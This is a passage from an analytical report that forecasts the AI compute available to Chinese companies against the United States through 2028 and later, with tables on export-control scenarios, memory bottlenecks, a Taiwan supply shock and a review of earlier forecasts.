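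| Total available to Chinese companies (million H100e) | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls as they stand | 3.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Remote access closed in practice | 3.8 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| H200-class sales allowed | 3.8 | 6.2 | 9.3 |

Closing remote access lowers the 2028 total by 11 percent, and allowing H200s raises it by 14 percent. Both effects are limited because by 2028 China gets most of its new compute from its own factories. Chinese companies that lost their rented chips could also replace them with smuggled ones. Making up the whole loss this way would require smuggling to almost double, to just under 1 million H100e a year.

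### Set against the United States

The comparison starts from the 36 million H100e that the United States would have at the end of 2026 if it keeps its 72 percent share. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. A lower rate is also plausible, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's yearly output to about double each year, from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028.

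| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock (million H100e) | 36 | 72–90 | 144–225 |
| Ratio to China, controls as they stand | 9 | 13–16 | 18–28 |
| Ratio, remote access closed in practice | 9 | 15–18 | 20–31 |
| Ratio, H200-class sales allowed | 9 | 12–14 | 16–24 |

The US growth rate affects the 2028 ratio between US and Chinese compute more than the choice of policy does, so a forecaster who studies only China's compute will miss the larger source of uncertainty.

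H200 sales could also slow the growth of American compute slightly. At the ratio IFP calculated, a million new H200s would reduce the supply to American customers by about 1.7 million H100e, or roughly 2 percent of the US stock in 2027.

### Published forecasts

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It tests two policies. In the first, President Trump makes deals with China, and Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

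| Rhodium's ratio of US to Chinese compute | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If the US total is the same in both cases, a rise in the ratio from 7 to 12 means strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with about 40 percent less compute in 2027. In the simple model above, ending legal imports and almost all smuggling and renting in 2027 would remove only about a quarter. Rhodium therefore probably counts many more rented chips, which would also explain why its ratios are lower. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely.

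Epoch AI compares only Huawei and Nvidia. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce around 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia through 2028. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei does better, at 1.4 percent in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. The reason for the shortfall also changes:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
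| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

As CXMT expands, Huawei is limited less by memory and more by the weakness of its chips, so smuggling memory has a limited effect. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

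Europe 2031 forecasts power capacity instead of H100e. It projects about 370 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide by 2031, with China's share rising from 11 percent to about 15. The United States would have a little under 70 percent, Europe slightly above 5, and the remaining countries around 11. The forecast assumes that growth slows from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because ASML can't build extreme ultraviolet machines fast enough. The figures for China's share come from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project.

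The 15 percent is a share of the world's gigawatts, and China's share of H100e would be smaller because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. China has 11.5 percent of today's gigawatts but about 5 percent of today's H100e. At that ratio, 15 percent of the gigawatts in 2031 would be about 6.5 percent of the H100e, and less if Nvidia's efficiency improves faster than Huawei's. Europe 2031 still has China's share rising, while in the simple model the chips in China fall from about 6 percent of the world's total at the end of 2026 to between 2 and 4 percent at the end of 2028. Both can be right only if China's compute grows much faster than the world's from 2029.

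### Could China catch up after 2030?

People who expect China to catch up in the 2030s argue that by then it will have its own advanced lithography, a large memory industry and more electricity than it needs. Epoch AI's evidence supports parts of this argument. In its optimistic case, China reaches 2 million memory wafers a month at the end of 2030, against the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is at least 12 times its projected 2028 output with Chinese memory, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

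Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines for advanced lithography until after 2030, so until then Huawei is relying on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area without printing them smaller. Huawei has started with phone chips, where it reports 54 percent higher density, and plans its first Ascend AI chip made this way for 2030. The difficulty is yield. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of small phone dies work, about half of the stacks made from two of them will. At the same defect rate, about 1 percent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work.

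Export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding two layers. Besi, the leading maker of one of these tools, made 45 percent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. The US government could still restrict these tools, so China may not be able to rely on this route.

The time China would need to catch up is

years = ln(US compute ÷ Chinese compute) ÷ ln(Chinese growth factor ÷ US growth factor)

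If US compute growth slows to 1.25-fold a year, the rate Europe 2031 forecasts for the world, and China's compute grows 1.9-fold a year, China would catch up about four years after 2030 if the US then has 5 times as much compute, and about seven years after if it has 17 times as much. Both ratios are Rhodium's for 2030 under strict enforcement. China could therefore catch up in the mid-2030s, but only if its compute keeps growing quickly for years after growth elsewhere has slowed.

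### The inputs that could surprise most

If CXMT's expansion of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) production runs a year late, China loses about 0.9 million H100e by the end of 2028, about as much as if it lost almost all its rented chips. China could gain from chip designs that need less memory. Nvidia is considering versions of its Rubin Ultra chip with much less HBM than it first planned, and Huawei could do the same. But a chip that does more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory needs more logic silicon, so the shortage could move from CXMT's memory to SMIC's logic dies.

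**Chipmaking tools.** SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20 percent, according to Epoch AI, while TSMC's should stay about twice as dense as SMIC's. A working Chinese extreme ultraviolet lithography machine before 2030 would raise the forecast most, although a factory would still need time to make good chips with it. Tighter rules on parts and repairs could lower the forecast by reducing the output of machines that China already has.

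A shortage of electricity is more likely to slow the United States than China. Adding 36 million H100e in 2027 would take about 30 gigawatts if all the chips were Blackwells. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, and if that held for 8-bit arithmetic, the same compute would need less than 6 gigawatts. China's domestic output of 1.8 million H100e in 2028 would need about 6 gigawatts at roughly the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site. China will therefore probably run short of chips before power.

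**Capital.** China's leading technology companies are more than doubling their investment in 2026. If that continued, they could afford far more chips than the model's forecast includes, and more money would go to CXMT and SMIC. A fall in AI investment would reduce the US compute forecast more in absolute terms, because that forecast depends on companies continuing to spend several times as much.

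**Enforcement.** BIS can approve or refuse the same licence application without changing a rule. The official in charge of BIS had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections may make policy stricter. The Institute for Progress expects rented compute to reach a third of China's total by the end of 2027. If it grew to that share and BIS approved most applications, Chinese companies would have about 10.6 million H100e at the end of 2028 instead of 8.1 million.

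### A supply shock in Taiwan

A war or blockade around Taiwan would invalidate all of these forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It reached this figure by tracing chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. According to an estimate published by Insurance Journal (2026), a Taiwan conflict would reduce China's GDP by 11 percent in the first year and US GDP by 6.6 percent.

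These figures describe whole economies, and the result for AI compute could be the opposite. The United States depends on Taiwan for nearly all its new AI chips, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* stresses, while China increasingly makes its own. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that everyone would lose Taiwan's output but that Chinese factories would be disrupted less, because an enemy would struggle to stop them without bombing them.

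Suppose Taiwan's output stops at the start of 2028, no foreign chips reach China after that, and Chinese factories carry on as planned. In the model, the United States would then have 68 to 86 million H100e at the end of 2028, and China about 7.2 million. The ratio would be 10 to 12, compared with 18 to 28 without the shock. The American lead would shrink a lot but remain large, because the chips Americans had already installed would keep working.

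China could also cause a shock without a war. It supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, and about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking needs, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*.

### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts from 2025 can already be compared with the best current estimates. Those estimates are uncertain too, especially for Huawei's output.

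Most forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output were too low because they missed its stockpile of foreign memory and TSMC dies. Hidden supply also affects estimates of smuggling. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman thought smugglers had probably moved "tens of thousands" of powerful Nvidia chips. A month earlier, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) had put the total for 2024 alone well above 100,000, and Epoch AI later put it higher still. Estimates of hidden supply tend to rise as investigators find more cases, so an analyst should leave a wider margin of error above a first estimate than below it.

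Forecasts of chip quality erred in the other direction. Blablová and Rahman noted that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown by about 24 percent a year, against 13 percent elsewhere, and thought China's next generation might catch up, though they warned that the controls on HBM could prevent this. The 950DT reaches 4 terabytes per second, while Nvidia's Rubin reaches 22. The trend was real, but it did not reliably predict Nvidia's next chip. Their broader forecast, that China would stay at least one generation behind, has held up well.

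McGuire's forecast of Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's was more accurate than most forecasters' estimates of Huawei's chip count. He also forecast that Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027. That matches Epoch AI's latest figure, but reported delays to the Rubin Ultra racks could push the date back. He cited a Goldman Sachs projection that investment by Chinese cloud companies would stay largely flat until 2027, but that investment is more than doubling in 2026.

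Predictions about policy have the worst record, because they depend on decisions in both Washington and Beijing. Apricitas Economics relayed a rumour that Beijing would let three companies import up to 400,000 H200s, but several large companies had received only about 10,000 each by November 2026. In 2023 SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* warned that the October 2022 thresholds would not stop China from breaking through. It was right that the thresholds were too loose, but BIS tightened them a few weeks after it was published, so we can't know whether the rest of the forecast would have come true.

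Forecasts about AI models have been more accurate when they treated capability and compute separately. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that Chinese models were catching up on benchmarks while the United States kept a large lead in total compute. Since then, Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, and the United States has kept its lead in compute.

Forecasts are easier to score if forecasters say in advance what would prove them wrong. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) includes a set of forecasting questions with its analysis. For the model above, the most useful early test is CXMT's HBM production at the end of 2027. If it is well below 55,000 wafers a month, the forecast of 1.8 million H100e of domestic output in 2028 is too high, unless Huawei has found another source of memory.
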